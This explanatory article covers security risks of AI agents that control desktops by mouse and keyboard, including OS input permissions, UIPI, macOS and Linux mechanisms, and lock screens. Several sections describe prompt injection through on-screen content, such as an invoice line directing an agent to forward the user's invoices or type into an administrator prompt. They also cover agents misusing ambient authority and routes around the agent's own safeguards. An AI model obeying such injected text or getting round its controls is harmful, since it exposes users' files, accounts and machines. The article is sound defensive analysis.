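# Security risks of AI agents that control a desktop by mouse and keyboard

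## How an AI agent operates a desktop, and what can go wrong

A desktop agent is an AI system that operates a graphical desktop with mouse and keyboard input. An AI model uses a picture of the screen to pick a place to click or some text to type, and ordinary software on the computer produces the click or keystrokes. The agent can therefore do most things a person can do by hand in a window, including making changes in old programs that have no programming interface.

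Agents that control the mouse and keyboard create a security problem because desktop operating systems largely assume that this input reflects what the signed-in user wants. A click on "Delete", "Send" or "Allow" therefore counts as the user's decision. When an agent clicks, the program usually receives much the same event, even though the agent may have misread a screenshot or acted on a sentence that a stranger put into a web page. Many of these agents also work inside the user's own session, which is the set of programs running for one signed-in user, with its own desktop, clipboard and input.

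### Desktop agents in use in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released screen control for macOS as a research preview in March 2026 and added Windows on 3 April (The Decoder, 2026). Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* now lists it as a beta for individual subscribers on both systems, in Cowork (an assistant for general office work) and Claude Code (a programming tool). The command-line version of Claude Code supports it only on macOS, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*.

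OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex the same ability on macOS in April and later on Windows 11, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of the feature in its Copilot assistant for macOS and Windows on 1 October. Google's version runs in the Gemini app for Mac and is limited for now to English and the United States, according to Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*. It also requires a paid plan, according to The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*.

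Microsoft has moved more slowly with its own agent. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) described Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in Windows programs, as an experiment for people who test early versions of Windows. At an event on 7 October 2026, the company said Copilot would be able to act on local files with the user's permission. Engadget's *Everything announced at Microsoft's Windows and Surface event* also reports that Meta's agent Muse is coming to Windows as a native app, and mentions Perplexity's Personal Computer on the Mac. Agents use Linux mainly in developers' set-ups, which give them a desktop inside a container or virtual machine.

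These products differ in how much of the screen they take over. On Windows, Codex works on the active desktop and moves the user's own pointer, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). Claude works in background windows by default on recent versions of macOS, and Gemini works in what Google calls an isolated background window. A background window interrupts the user less, but it does not necessarily confine the agent. Anthropic says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications" (a sandbox limits what a program can reach).

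### From screenshot to click

The model operates the computer only through a program called the harness, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares to the hands on the keyboard and mouse. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes nearly the same arrangement, with 17 actions the model can request, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking and typing.

Suppose a user has an invoice PDF open beside a budget spreadsheet and asks the agent to copy the invoice total into cell B7.

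1. The harness sends the task to the model. The model typically asks for a screenshot first, and the harness captures the screen and returns the image.
2. The model finds the total in the image, say 4,180, and finds cell B7. It answers with a short list of requests: a left click at a pair of coordinates, the text "4180", the Enter key, another screenshot.
3. The harness turns the click request into a mouse event and passes it to the operating system. This is synthetic input: mouse or keyboard events generated by software instead of by a person's hand on a device. The operating system delivers the event to whatever lies at that point on the screen. If that is the spreadsheet, the spreadsheet takes focus, the state that decides which window receives the next keystroke.
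4. The harness generates the keystrokes, and the operating system sends them to the window that has focus. Nothing in the request names a file, a sheet or a cell.
5. The harness captures the screen again. If the new image shows 4180 in B7, the model ends with a written answer. Otherwise it requests more actions, and the loop goes round again.

An agent can click in the wrong place if its harness doesn't convert coordinates correctly. Harnesses often shrink large screenshots to reduce processing. On a 16-inch MacBook Pro, according to Anthropic, Claude Code reduces an image of 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887. The harness must then multiply the model's coordinates by 3456 / 1372, or about 2.52, to match the original image. A cell that the model locates at (700, 400) in the small image is at about (1763, 1007) in the original. A harness that skips the multiplication clicks more than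 1,000 pixels too far left and 600 too high. Orgo, a vendor of computers for AI agents, warns its customers that no error appears when this happens. Finished products handle the conversion themselves, so the risk falls mostly on developers who build their own harness.

Timing is the harder problem. Both companies' tools now let the model request several actions at once, as in step 2, which saves time but means the model doesn't see the screen between the click and the Enter key. Anthropic tells developers to run the actions in order and stop at the first failure, because typed text goes into whatever the preceding click focused. This rule can miss a click that lands on the wrong window, because the harness did perform the click and can return "OK".

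*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), classifies this as a time-of-check/time-of-use failure, in which a condition that was true when the agent looked is no longer true when it acts. If a calendar reminder opens over the spreadsheet just after the first screenshot and takes focus, the keystrokes meant for B7 go to the reminder, and Enter may press its default button. The closing screenshot can show the error, but only after the keystrokes have been sent.

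### Clicks and named operations

Some programs offer an application programming interface (API), a set of named operations that other software can call. Through an API, the agent in the example would send a request to set cell B7 of a named sheet in a named file to 4180. Software can check each part of the request before anything changes, refuse it if the sheet does not exist or the agent should not be writing to that file, and keep a readable record of it.

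A left click at (700, 400) can select a cell at one moment and confirm a deletion at the next, depending on what is at that spot when the click arrives. A rule such as "never delete files" therefore cannot be enforced by checking the click alone. Whatever enforces the rule must also know what is under the pointer, which means reading the screen again, with the same chances of error.

Chen and colleagues point out that a shell command or an API call is often easier to audit than a click, but usually gives the agent more direct power over files, networks or processes, so one mistaken call can do more damage than one mistaken click. For example, a single command can erase a folder that would take several clicks and a confirmation to erase by hand. Because the command or call names the operation, a check has something definite to examine, but someone still has to write that check.

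An agent can also read the accessibility tree, the structure through which applications describe their windows and controls to screen readers for blind users. Starry Hope's *Vercel agent-desktop for AI Agents on Mac* describes a free tool that presses a control by its name and role, such as a button called "Reload", without moving the pointer. GitHub says that Copilot reads accessible content as well as the screen image. A control's name stays the same when its window moves, and a program can check it against a rule. But the application supplies the name, so a button called "Continue" may do almost anything.

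Vendors mostly treat screen control as a last resort. Claude in Cowork first tries a direct connection to the service, then a browser, and controls the screen only if neither will do. Anthropic says screen control is slower and more error-prone than a direct connection. OpenAI gives Codex users similar advice. This approach is sensible, but it concentrates screen control on old or specialised software with no other interface, where there are no named operations to check.

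### Instructions from strangers and borrowed power

Chen and colleagues write the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ given its internal state hₜ, its current observation oₜ, the user's goal g and the user's constraints c. The notation is useful mainly for showing where outsiders can influence the agent. The user supplies g and c, but the observation can include content from many sources. One screenshot can hold the user's own notes, a program's buttons, an advertisement and an email from a stranger. All of it reaches the model as input and can stay in its internal state for the next step.

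Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text or images in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. The invoice in the example might contain a line asking any AI assistant to forward the user's other invoices to an outside address. Microsoft calls the technique cross-prompt injection when the malicious content is in documents or user interface elements, and names data theft and malware installation as possible results.

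Vendors do not claim to have solved this problem. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to resist commands that appear on the screen and scans screenshots for them, but warns that Claude will sometimes follow them even against the user's instructions. OpenAI tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, however urgent the text on the screen looks. That rule is right, but when it is written in the model's instructions, it works only if the model follows it, because the operating system does not enforce it.

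How much an injected instruction can achieve depends on ambient authority, the power a program has because of the account it runs in, whether or not its task needs it. Copying a figure from a PDF into a spreadsheet requires only reading that PDF and writing one cell, but an agent running in the user's own account may also be able to reach every document there and a browser already signed in to mail and a bank. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the browser pane built into Claude's desktop app starts from a clean profile with none of the user's saved logins, while the company's Chrome extension shares the login state of the user's browser. An injected instruction can do far less in the clean profile because it starts without access to those accounts.

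Security engineers call the resulting failure a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The agent can open the user's mail, which the author of the invoice cannot do. If the agent obeys the hidden line, the mail program handles a request from a signed-in user who is allowed to send mail. Every access check passes, because the checks establish only which account is acting, not whose purpose the action serves.

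### What is at stake, and where harm comes from

An agent may copy, alter or delete the user's files. Anything visible on the screen is also at risk, because the harness sends screenshots to the model, and Anthropic warns that these can include other people's personal data. When the user is signed in to online accounts, the harm can extend beyond the computer. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the manual page for Codex, notes that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account, and a sent message or payment can be hard to undo.

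OpenAI counts typing a password or one-time code into a web form as transmitting it, even before anyone presses "Submit". A page's code can read a field as the agent types. Administrator rights matter most, because they can turn a problem in one account into control of the whole machine. OpenAI says Codex cannot authenticate as an administrator.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. It can misread a digit, work in the wrong window, or accurately carry out a request when it should have stopped. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this last kind of error on an Ubuntu desktop with 300 tasks, all of which began with a harmless instruction. In 141 of them, carrying out the task would itself cause harm, for example by sending an outsider a document that contained confidential credentials. Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in 40.4% of those 141 tasks and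 Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 62.4%. Because the researchers built a hazard into every task and counted a task as harmful if any one of three runs went wrong, these figures are not error rates for everyday work. The models also date from 2025. Still, they missed many cues that would have made a careful assistant stop.

Attackers who have no access to the computer can still target the agent by placing hostile text or images where it will read them, such as in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The success rate of these attacks varies widely with the model and the test.

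Physical access is a separate risk. Anthropic says that Claude keeps working while the user is away and that the computer must stay awake, which may leave the desktop unlocked and unattended. Users can also control Codex on a Windows machine from the ChatGPT phone app, and send tasks to Claude's desktop app from a phone. Anyone holding that phone while it is unlocked may be able to instruct an agent that can reach the desktop's files and accounts. Codex on the Mac has an optional mode that accepts such tasks even after the computer's screen has locked.

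Other software on the machine can also interfere with the agent. A harmless program can disrupt it by opening a window at the wrong moment, and a malicious one may do so on purpose or try to use the agent's permissions. On macOS, an agent that runs inside a terminal (the window for typed commands) relies on permissions that belong to the terminal app, as Starry Hope explains, so they are not specific to the agent. The agent's own controls are also a target. OpenAI bars Codex from operating terminals or the Codex app itself, because doing so could bypass its security policies. How much a hostile program can do depends first on whether the operating system lets it send input to other programs' windows, which Windows, macOS and Linux handle differently.

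## Which programs may generate mouse and keyboard input

To copy an invoice total into a spreadsheet, an agent needs to capture the screen and generate clicks and keystrokes that the spreadsheet will accept. Screen readers, remote-support tools and much malware need the same two abilities. Most of the rules that decide which programs get them predate desktop agents. Their designers had disabled users and attackers in mind, and the rules fit agents unevenly.

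### Windows messages and SendInput

Windows sends a program a message whenever the user presses a key, moves the mouse or clicks a control in it, and other programs can also send messages to its windows (Microsoft, 2002). A program can put text into another program's text box by sending a message directly to the box, even when the box doesn't have focus.

An agent that works from screenshots usually has only a screen position to act on, so it needs the SendInput function. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) describes this function as a back door into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use to report user input. The function works at the bottom of the input system, and higher layers decide which window receives the input. According to Microsoft (2025), Windows treats this input like real input. Windows marks the events as injected, but few ordinary programs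 check for the mark.

Windows keeps the events of one SendInput call together, so the user's keystrokes cannot come between them. But according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, the function does not reset keys that are already down. If the user is holding Ctrl, the agent's letters may act as keyboard shortcuts.

### Shatter attacks

Before Windows Vista, any program on the user's desktop could control any window there, even those of much more powerful programs, according to Google Project Zero, a team that searches for undiscovered software flaws. Several Windows processes ran on the signed-in user's desktop as LocalSystem, an account with full control of the machine. A user with few rights could send messages to such a process and try to make it act on their behalf, a technique security researchers called a shatter attack.

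*Exploiting the Win32 API* (Paget, 2002) presented the technique in August 2002 as probably the first public example of a new class of attacks. That December, Microsoft patched a timer flaw that allowed such attacks. A Windows program can set a timer and name a piece of its own code to run when the time is up, and Windows then delivers a timer message. Windows did not check that the receiving program had set a timer, so another program could send the message with a code address of its choosing. Whatever was at that address would run with the receiving program's rights. An attacker needed a valid login and the ability to run a program, and could gain complete control of the computer. The patch made Windows refuse to run timer code that the receiving program had not registered.

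Microsoft and Paget disagreed about how fundamental the problem was. Microsoft first responded that all processes on one desktop are peers by design, so the mistake was putting powerful processes there at all. By December it instead held that a powerful program could share the desktop safely if it checked every request, and it blamed the timer flaw for defeating even careful programs. Paget argued in slides for a 2003 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that Windows could offer no general protection without changes to its architecture or its programming interface.

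Paget was right, at least about the remedy, since Microsoft changed the architecture in Vista. The slides also list what an attacker might want to do, including switching off antivirus software automatically and using a program's user interface in place of its API. A desktop agent uses that second technique with the user's consent.

### Integrity levels and UIPI

Windows Vista gave every process an integrity level, a label that ranks how trusted it is. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* lists the values as 0x1000 for Low, 0x2000 for Medium, 0x3000 for High and 0x4000 for System. Most applications run at Medium, tasks that need administrator rights at High, and system services at System. Low is for internet-facing programs that an attacker could easily compromise, such as Internet Explorer in its protected mode.

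Windows needed the labels because a program's user account alone no longer determined its rights. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens (records of a process's identity and rights), according to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*. Nearly all programs run with the Medium token, and a program gets the High one only after the user consents. Two programs on the same screen can therefore belong to the same user but have different rights.

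User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) applies the labels to windows. Put simply, a process A may control a window of process B only if

level(A) ≥ level(B).

Suppose the user with the invoice has also opened a command prompt as administrator. The prompt runs at High integrity and the agent's harness at Medium. A hidden line in the invoice leads the model to ask the harness to enter a command in that prompt. If the harness sends the text as a message, Windows compares the harness's level (0x2000) with the prompt's (0x3000) and drops the message. SendInput also fails, because it reaches only programs at an equal or lower level. UIPI also stops the harness from hooking into the prompt, which means inserting its own code into the path of the prompt's messages.

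The harness may not detect that Windows has blocked its input. According to Microsoft, the functions that send messages return success even when Windows has discarded the message. SendInput fails, but neither its return value nor the error code shows that UIPI was the reason. An agent that relies on these results can continue as if its last action had worked, so checking a new screenshot is more reliable.

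UIPI is a narrow protection because it doesn't block input between programs at the same integrity level. An agent running at Medium can operate the user's mail, browser and documents without special permission, and so can any other Medium program. If the agent runs at Medium, malware at that level in the user's account could type into the agent's chat box or click "Allow" when the agent asks for approval.

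UIPI also does little to stop programs from reading other windows. A program can generally send a higher-level window messages that fetch its text, but not messages that change it. Programs at all levels share the clipboard and the screen surface, and Windows lets an ordinary desktop program capture the screen without asking for permission. The Medium agent can see everything in the administrator's command prompt and send it to the model in a screenshot, though it cannot type there. UIPI does not stop a program from painting over a higher-level window either. A hostile program could cover part of an administrator's window with a false picture, which the agent would read as real.

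Microsoft says that Vista does not enforce a strict boundary even between Medium and High. High programs commonly read settings and files that Medium programs can change. The protection also depends on the agent running at Medium. If a user starts it with "Run as administrator", it runs at High, and UIPI lets it type into any High program's window on the desktop.

### Screen readers and the UI Access flag

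Under UIPI, a screen reader running at Medium integrity could not properly read an administrator's window or press its buttons, which would have kept blind users from using part of their own computer. Microsoft therefore created UI Access, a flag that exempts a process from many UIPI restrictions. According to Microsoft, a process with the flag can bring a window to the foreground, control any application window with SendInput, and read input meant for programs at every integrity level.

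UIPI would be worthless if a program could get these powers just by requesting them. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program that requires UI* (2012) describes an attacker who waits until the user opens an administrator's command prompt and then types into it. Windows therefore sets three conditions.

- **A declaration.** The program must ask for UI Access in its manifest, a block of settings built into the file.
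- **A signature.** It must carry a digital signature that leads back to a certificate authority the computer trusts. This makes the publisher identify itself, and lets the authority revoke the certificate if the publisher turns out to be malicious.
- **A protected folder.** The file must be somewhere that only administrators can write, such as Program Files. Otherwise an attacker could put a rogue library next to a legitimate screen reader, and the screen reader would load it.

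An administrator can turn off the folder requirement, but Windows still checks the signature, according to Microsoft's *Only elevate UIAccess applications that are installed in secure locations*. Google Project Zero explains that Windows starts a qualifying program without a prompt because some users need the program to answer prompts.

Microsoft's documents conflict on which windows a UI Access program can control. When an administrator starts one from an ordinary Medium session, it runs at High and can control other High windows. When a standard user starts one, Windows raises its level by only 0x10, to 0x2010, which protects it from Medium programs but is still below High (0x3000). Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* says that such a program cannot control High windows. The Vista design document says it can control any window, and Project Zero's analysis also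 found that it can send messages to higher-level programs, though it cannot insert code into them. When judging risk, it is safer to assume that it can control any window.

The folder check has failed more than once. In 2017 Project Zero reported that an ordinary user could give a file a name that made the check treat it as being inside the Windows directory. More recently the team found that Windows would install signed app packages, without administrator rights, into a folder that counted as protected. Microsoft has fixed both flaws. Five of the nine ways the team found to bypass Administrator Protection, a newer Windows safeguard, also depended on UI Access.

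Microsoft says that only assistive technologies should use the flag, though an agent's developer might want it so that the agent can finish tasks that now stop at an administrator's window. Microsoft's advice is especially sound for agents because the signature identifies an agent's publisher but doesn't cover the text the agent reads, such as an invoice, which also affects its actions. With UI Access, the hidden line in the example could have led the agent to send input to the command prompt.

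### macOS permissions

On a Mac, a program needs the user's Accessibility permission to click, type and read the controls in other programs. To capture what those programs display, it needs a second permission, which Apple now calls Screen & System Audio Recording and most vendors still call Screen Recording. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for both. An agent with only Screen Recording could read the total on an invoice but could not enter it. If it had only Accessibility, it could press buttons and read the accessibility tree but could not take screenshots of other programs.

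The user has to turn on Accessibility in System Settings; clicking a button in the alert is not enough. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* says that the permission exists to stop programs from using accessibility features to get around other protections. For example, macOS requires a separate permission to read the user's contacts, but a program that has Accessibility and lacks that permission could open the Contacts app and read the names from its window. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that granting Accessibility also gives a program access to contacts, calendar and other information.

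A single Accessibility grant applies across applications because it records only which program may act, not which programs it may act on. That suits a screen reader, which would be useless if it worked in only some programs, but it suits an agent much less. A user who turns on Accessibility so that an agent can use one spreadsheet also lets it operate the mail program, the password manager and any program they install later.

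macOS does have a narrower model. Its Automation permission, which covers named commands sent from one program to another, applies to a pair: this program may control that one. Clicks and keystrokes have no equivalent. The limits that agents place on themselves, such as asking before they open a new application, are therefore rules in the vendor's software, and macOS would accept the clicks without them.

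Apple's *App privacy access settings* lists Input Monitoring as a separate permission, for programs that watch what the user types. An agent has no obvious need for it, so a request for it should make a user suspicious. Companies that manage their employees' Macs also have a setting named Post Event, which according to Apple lets chosen programs send synthetic events.

The Screen Recording permission is also broad. Apple offers a window picker that lets the user share only one window, but a program with the general permission can bypass it. Since macOS Sequoia, the system has reminded users of this and made them renew the permission every month, after testers objected to weekly prompts, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024). A monthly reminder may alert users to a program they have forgotten, but it is unlikely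 to stop anyone who uses an agent every day from renewing its permission.

Apple is changing the permissions again in macOS 27. Companies could previously grant Accessibility to their own security tools remotely, without a prompt. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, developers reported that this stopped working in early test versions and later returned in a form that users can switch off. An Apple engineer confirmed that the company wants the user to be in control. Apple's documented replacement is a prompt with "Allow" already selected, so users may have less control than that statement suggests.

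One developer in the thread also reported that a late test version had renamed the permission "Device Control and Data Access". Apple's user guide for macOS 27 still calls it Accessibility. The longer name would be better, because few people would guess from "Accessibility" that they are handing over control of the whole desktop.

The permission that remote-control tools need may now be elsewhere in the settings. In another forum thread, *Public API to silently query "Remote Desktop" TCC authorization status*, the developer of a remote-support program found a Remote Desktop permission in a test version of macOS 27. Granting either this permission or the screen recording permission did not grant the other. Neither limits a program to viewing particular applications.

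### X11 and Wayland on Linux

Linux has two display systems in wide use, and they take nearly opposite positions on synthetic input.

In X11, the older system, a central program, the X server, draws the windows and distributes input, and applications connect to it as clients. A client usually has to present a secret key to connect, but any program running under the user's account can read the file that holds the key. Once connected, a client can capture the whole screen, watch keystrokes meant for other windows and generate mouse and keyboard input. X11 does not prompt the user to approve any of this or keep a list of approved programs.

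The slides for Paget's Black Hat talk describe X11 as "good from the ground up" compared with Windows. One reason Paget gave was that X11 messages are notifications, not commands, so a message cannot determine which code the receiving program runs. Another was that X11 flags events created by another client, so an application can ignore them. The terminal program xterm ignores them by default.

That defence works only against one way of sending events. The XTEST extension, written for automated testing and commonly used by automation tools, makes the X server itself produce the input, so the events lack the flag. X11 therefore doesn't have the timer flaw, but it still allows keystroke injection and has nothing like UIPI. If the user has a terminal open as root, the Linux administrator account, any other client can type commands into it. X11 has a security extension that restricts untrusted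 clients, but desktops seldom use it for local programs because it breaks many applications.

In Wayland, the newer system, a single program called the compositor draws the screen and routes input. The core protocol does not let an application capture another program's window or send keystrokes to it. An application receives keystrokes only while one of its own windows has focus. As a result, early Wayland desktops had trouble with screen sharing and remote control.

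Most desktops now handle both through portals, which are services that stand between an application and the rest of the desktop. An agent that wanted to work on the invoice would go through these steps:

1. The harness asks the remote-desktop portal for a session and names the kinds of device it wants to imitate: keyboard, pointer or touchscreen.
2. It asks in the same session for a picture of a monitor or a window.
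3. The desktop shows a dialog, in which the user chooses what to share and approves or refuses.
4. If the user approves, the harness receives a video stream and can send events to the compositor, which delivers them as it would deliver input from a real device.

The approval can last for one session or, where the desktop supports it, until the user revokes it. A newer interface, libei, lets the compositor keep emulated input separate from real keyboard input and cut it off at any time. This is the most careful arrangement of any system described here, but as on the Mac, keystrokes still go to whichever window has focus, even if the user has limited screen capture to the spreadsheet's window.

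How much protection a Wayland user has depends on the compositor. Some compositors, including Sway, offer protocols for virtual keyboards and screen capture that ordinary programs can use without a permission dialog. Old X11 applications on a Wayland desktop usually share one X server, where they can still spy on each other. On many Linux desktops, under Wayland as well as X11, any program outside a sandbox can also connect to the accessibility tree, read text and press buttons. A program running in the user's account can also edit the user's start-up files, which no display system prevents.

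X11 lets an agent type into every window of a desktop. That access is hard to justify on a person's everyday machine. It is a smaller risk in the containers and virtual machines that developers set up for agents, because the agent gains little from it if nobody else uses the desktop.

### Virtual devices in the kernel

The Linux kernel lets a program create a virtual input device, such as a keyboard. The program opens a special file, /dev/uinput, declares which keys and buttons the device has, and then writes events to the file. The kernel passes these events to the X server or the Wayland compositor the same way it passes events from a physical device, so they bypass the portal and its dialog.

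Access to /dev/uinput is controlled only by the file's permissions. Normally only root can write to it, so a tool such as ydotool, which automates typing on Wayland, needs an administrator to set it up. Some software loosens the permissions for convenience, for instance to support game controllers. Every program running as the user can then type into every window, and Wayland's input protections do little to prevent it. A developer who gives an agent access to /dev/uinput to avoid the portal dialog also gives that access to every other program running under the same account.

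Windows drivers can also create virtual keyboards, but installing a driver requires administrator rights. UIPI does not block input from a virtual keyboard, because the input reaches Windows as if from hardware rather than from a Medium-integrity process.

### Keyboards that nobody is typing on

A USB device identifies its type to the computer when someone plugs it in. If it identifies itself as a keyboard, the operating system accepts its keystrokes as the user's typing and cannot check whether a person pressed the keys. Security testers have long used small devices that look like memory sticks to inject keystrokes this way, typing a prepared text within seconds without installing any software on the target.

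A remote keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) unit lets a person control a computer over a network. It plugs into the computer's video output and a USB port, streams the picture to that person, and relays their keystrokes and clicks. Administrators use these units to repair servers they cannot visit.

Software permissions do not apply to either. UIPI compares the integrity levels of two processes, and here no process sends the input. macOS requires the Accessibility permission for applications, not keyboards. The KVM does not need the Screen Recording permission either, because it takes the picture from the video cable.

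The checks that exist apply to the device itself. According to Apple, the user of a Mac laptop with Apple silicon has to approve a new USB accessory before it works, although a company can waive this for its machines. Windows and most Linux systems accept a new keyboard without the user's approval, unless an administrator has set up a rule against unknown devices. Approval helps protect against a USB stick that someone plugs in without the user's knowledge, but not against a device that the user meant to connect, because it doesn't limit what an accessory may type once allowed.

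An agent's harness could run on another computer and control the desktop through a KVM, taking screenshots from the video stream and sending clicks over the USB connection. Codex and Claude on the Mac use software permissions instead, but a KVM is attractive for old or locked-down machines because it works with any operating system and requires no installation.

If an agent controlled a computer through a KVM, with its harness running on another machine, malware on the controlled computer could not easily tamper with the harness, though it could still show the agent false images. The operating system could not restrict the agent to certain applications or keep it out of an administrator's window, so the harness would have to enforce any such limit from the screen image alone. Anyone who obtained the KVM's password could type on that computer, so the KVM would need as much protection as the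 computer.

The table sets the systems side by side.

| System | Who may inject input | Who may read the screen | Who grants it | How finely it is scoped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | Any program in the session, into windows at its own integrity level or lower; UI Access programs can reach higher | Any program in the session | Nobody, for ordinary programs; for UI Access, Windows checks the manifest, signature and folder | By integrity level, not by application |
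| macOS | Programs with the Accessibility permission | Programs with the Screen & System Audio Recording permission | The user, in System Settings; some changes need an administrator | By requesting program; the grant covers all target applications |
| Linux with X11 | Any connected client | Any connected client | Nobody; running in the user's account is normally enough | Not at all |
| Linux with Wayland portals | Programs with an approved remote-desktop session | Programs with an approved screen-sharing session | The user, in a dialog | Input by type of device; picture by monitor or window |
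| Linux virtual device | Programs that can write to /dev/uinput | The device gives no access to the screen | An administrator, through file permissions | Whole desktop |
| USB device or KVM | Whoever controls the hardware | A KVM captures the video output; a simple USB keyboard cannot | Whoever connects it; Apple silicon laptops also require approval of the accessory | Whole machine |

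## Lock screens and login screens

Suppose the user asks the agent to copy the invoice total and goes to lunch, and the computer locks itself ten minutes later. The harness keeps running and can still reach the model, but on most systems the agent can no longer see or click the spreadsheet, so it gets stuck. In May 2026 OpenAI added a feature to Codex on the Mac, called locked use, that lets the agent unlock the computer itself. Its safety depends on what the lock is supposed to prevent.

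### What a lock guarantees

A lock screen prevents people who walk up to a computer from using the session until the user authenticates, usually with a password, a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. The session keeps running while locked, so downloads continue and documents stay open in memory. The lock doesn't stop software that is already running in the session from reading the user's files and sending them over the network.

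Signing out goes further than locking the screen because it closes the user's programs, including any agent among them. A computer with a dark display may still be unlocked. The display may have switched off only to save power, and depending on the settings, the computer may not ask for a password until some time later. If the whole computer is asleep, the agent stops too.

Disk encryption protects a computer that is switched off. With FileVault, the Mac's disk encryption, the user's files stay unreadable after start-up until someone enters a password. After that, running programs can read them even while the screen is locked. A restart ends the agent's session, and someone normally has to sign in before the agent can run again.

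### Windows and Ctrl+Alt+Del

A Windows session can contain several desktops, each with its own windows, but only one at a time appears on the screen and receives input. The user's programs run on one of them. Windows shows the password or PIN box on another, which is reserved for Winlogon, the part of Windows that handles sign-in. Ordinary programs cannot open this secure desktop, so they cannot take screenshots of it, read its controls or type into it. Windows normally protects administrator prompts the same way.

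While the password box is showing, the harness's calls to SendInput fail, and its screenshot requests either fail or return a black image. But programs such as a spreadsheet stay open on the user's own desktop and can still send each other window messages, so an agent that presses controls by name instead of by screen position can sometimes keep working while the screen is locked.

Ctrl+Alt+Del is a secure attention sequence, a key combination that Windows always handles itself. This protects people from fake sign-in screens, because a malicious program can draw a copy of the password box but never receives the key combination. SendInput cannot produce it. By default, only assistive programs running on the secure desktop can simulate it, but an administrator can also allow services and other assistive programs to do so.

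Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete shows the user that the Windows sign-in screen is genuine. A KVM unit can send the same three keys, so the sequence doesn't prove that a person is present. Home computers seldom require it before sign-in.

Remote-desktop tools can legitimately get past the lock screen in two ways. Windows Remote Desktop requires the account's credentials before it connects, and on ordinary editions of Windows the computer's own monitor shows the lock screen while the remote user works. Many third-party support tools instead install a service that runs as LocalSystem, which requires administrator rights to install. The service is allowed to open the secure desktop and relay a technician's typing to it.

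Developers can also add a new way to sign in to Windows by writing a credential provider, but the provider normally has to give Windows a real credential, such as a password, to verify. An agent that unlocked Windows this way would have to store the user's password or something equivalent.

### The macOS login window and authorization plug-ins

On a Mac, a system program called the login window handles both signing in and unlocking. The user's programs keep running while the screen is locked, but the agent's screenshots no longer show them and its clicks don't reach them.

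Software can reach the password field on a Mac more easily than the one on Windows. Edovia's remote-desktop program, Screens, types the user's password at the Mac login window and presses Return. By default, the user must first authenticate on the device they are connecting from, for example with Face ID or Touch ID. Some utilities that unlock a Mac when the owner's phone comes near also type a stored password, but they run inside the user's session and use the Accessibility permission. macOS checks whether the password is correct but does little to check how it was entered.

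Apple also lets developers change the conditions for unlocking. macOS keeps a database of rights, such as the right to sign in or to unlock the screen, and each right has a rule that lists what must happen before macOS grants it. An authorization plug-in adds a step to the rule that runs the developer's code and returns a verdict such as "allow" or "deny". Depending on the rule, the plug-in's approval can be required in addition to the password or accepted instead of it.

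Companies use these plug-ins to let employees sign in with a smart card or a company-wide account. Installing one requires administrator rights because a faulty plug-in can lock the owner out of the Mac or let a stranger in.

### Lock screens on Linux

Under X11, the program that locks the screen is usually an ordinary client. It covers the display with a window and takes exclusive control of the keyboard and mouse. If it crashes, the window disappears and anyone at the computer can use the desktop.

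Sway and several other Wayland compositors avoid this with a protocol called ext-session-lock-v1, which works as follows.

1. A locking program asks the compositor to lock the session.
2. The compositor hides the ordinary windows and stops sending them input. It confirms the lock only once no monitor can still be showing them.
3. The locking program draws the password box and receives the keystrokes.
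4. When the password is correct, the locking program tells the compositor to unlock.

If the locking program crashes before sending the unlock request, the protocol requires the compositor to keep the session locked. The monitors go blank or continue to show the last locked picture, and the user may have to start another locking program or even lose the session. This is annoying, but a failed locking program should leave the session locked. GNOME, one of the most common Linux desktops, builds the lock screen into its compositor, so it has no separate locking program to crash.

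Keystrokes from a virtual device in the kernel reach a Linux lock screen just as real typing does, so a program that can create such a device and knows the password can unlock the session. By default, GNOME does not let a remote-desktop connection to the user's session continue once the screen locks. A separate remote-login mode lets the user sign in over the network.

Local software often doesn't need the password to unlock the screen. On many Linux desktops, a program running in the user's account can send the system's login manager a request to release the lock. An agent with access to a command line may therefore be able to unlock the desktop it runs on.

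### How Codex unlocks a Mac

Until May 2026, someone who wanted to send Codex desktop tasks from a phone had to leave the Mac unlocked, which heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* calls insecure. OpenAI announced locked use on 21 May. It is off until the user enables it in the settings, and enabling it installs an authorization plug-in. OpenAI describes the safeguards in its manual, and for the invoice task they would work roughly like this:

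1. The user, still at lunch, sends the task from a phone already paired with the Mac.
2. Codex needs the spreadsheet and finds the Mac locked. Before unlocking, it checks whether the attempt belongs to an active, trusted turn, meaning a stretch of work that it is doing at that moment on a user's instructions.
3. If so, the unlock goes ahead. The authorization is short-lived and covers only this attempt. Outside it, Codex refuses and asks the user to unlock the Mac by hand if necessary.
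4. Codex covers every display and works on the real desktop behind the covers.
5. If Codex detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again. It then stops unlocking automatically until the user has unlocked the Mac by hand.

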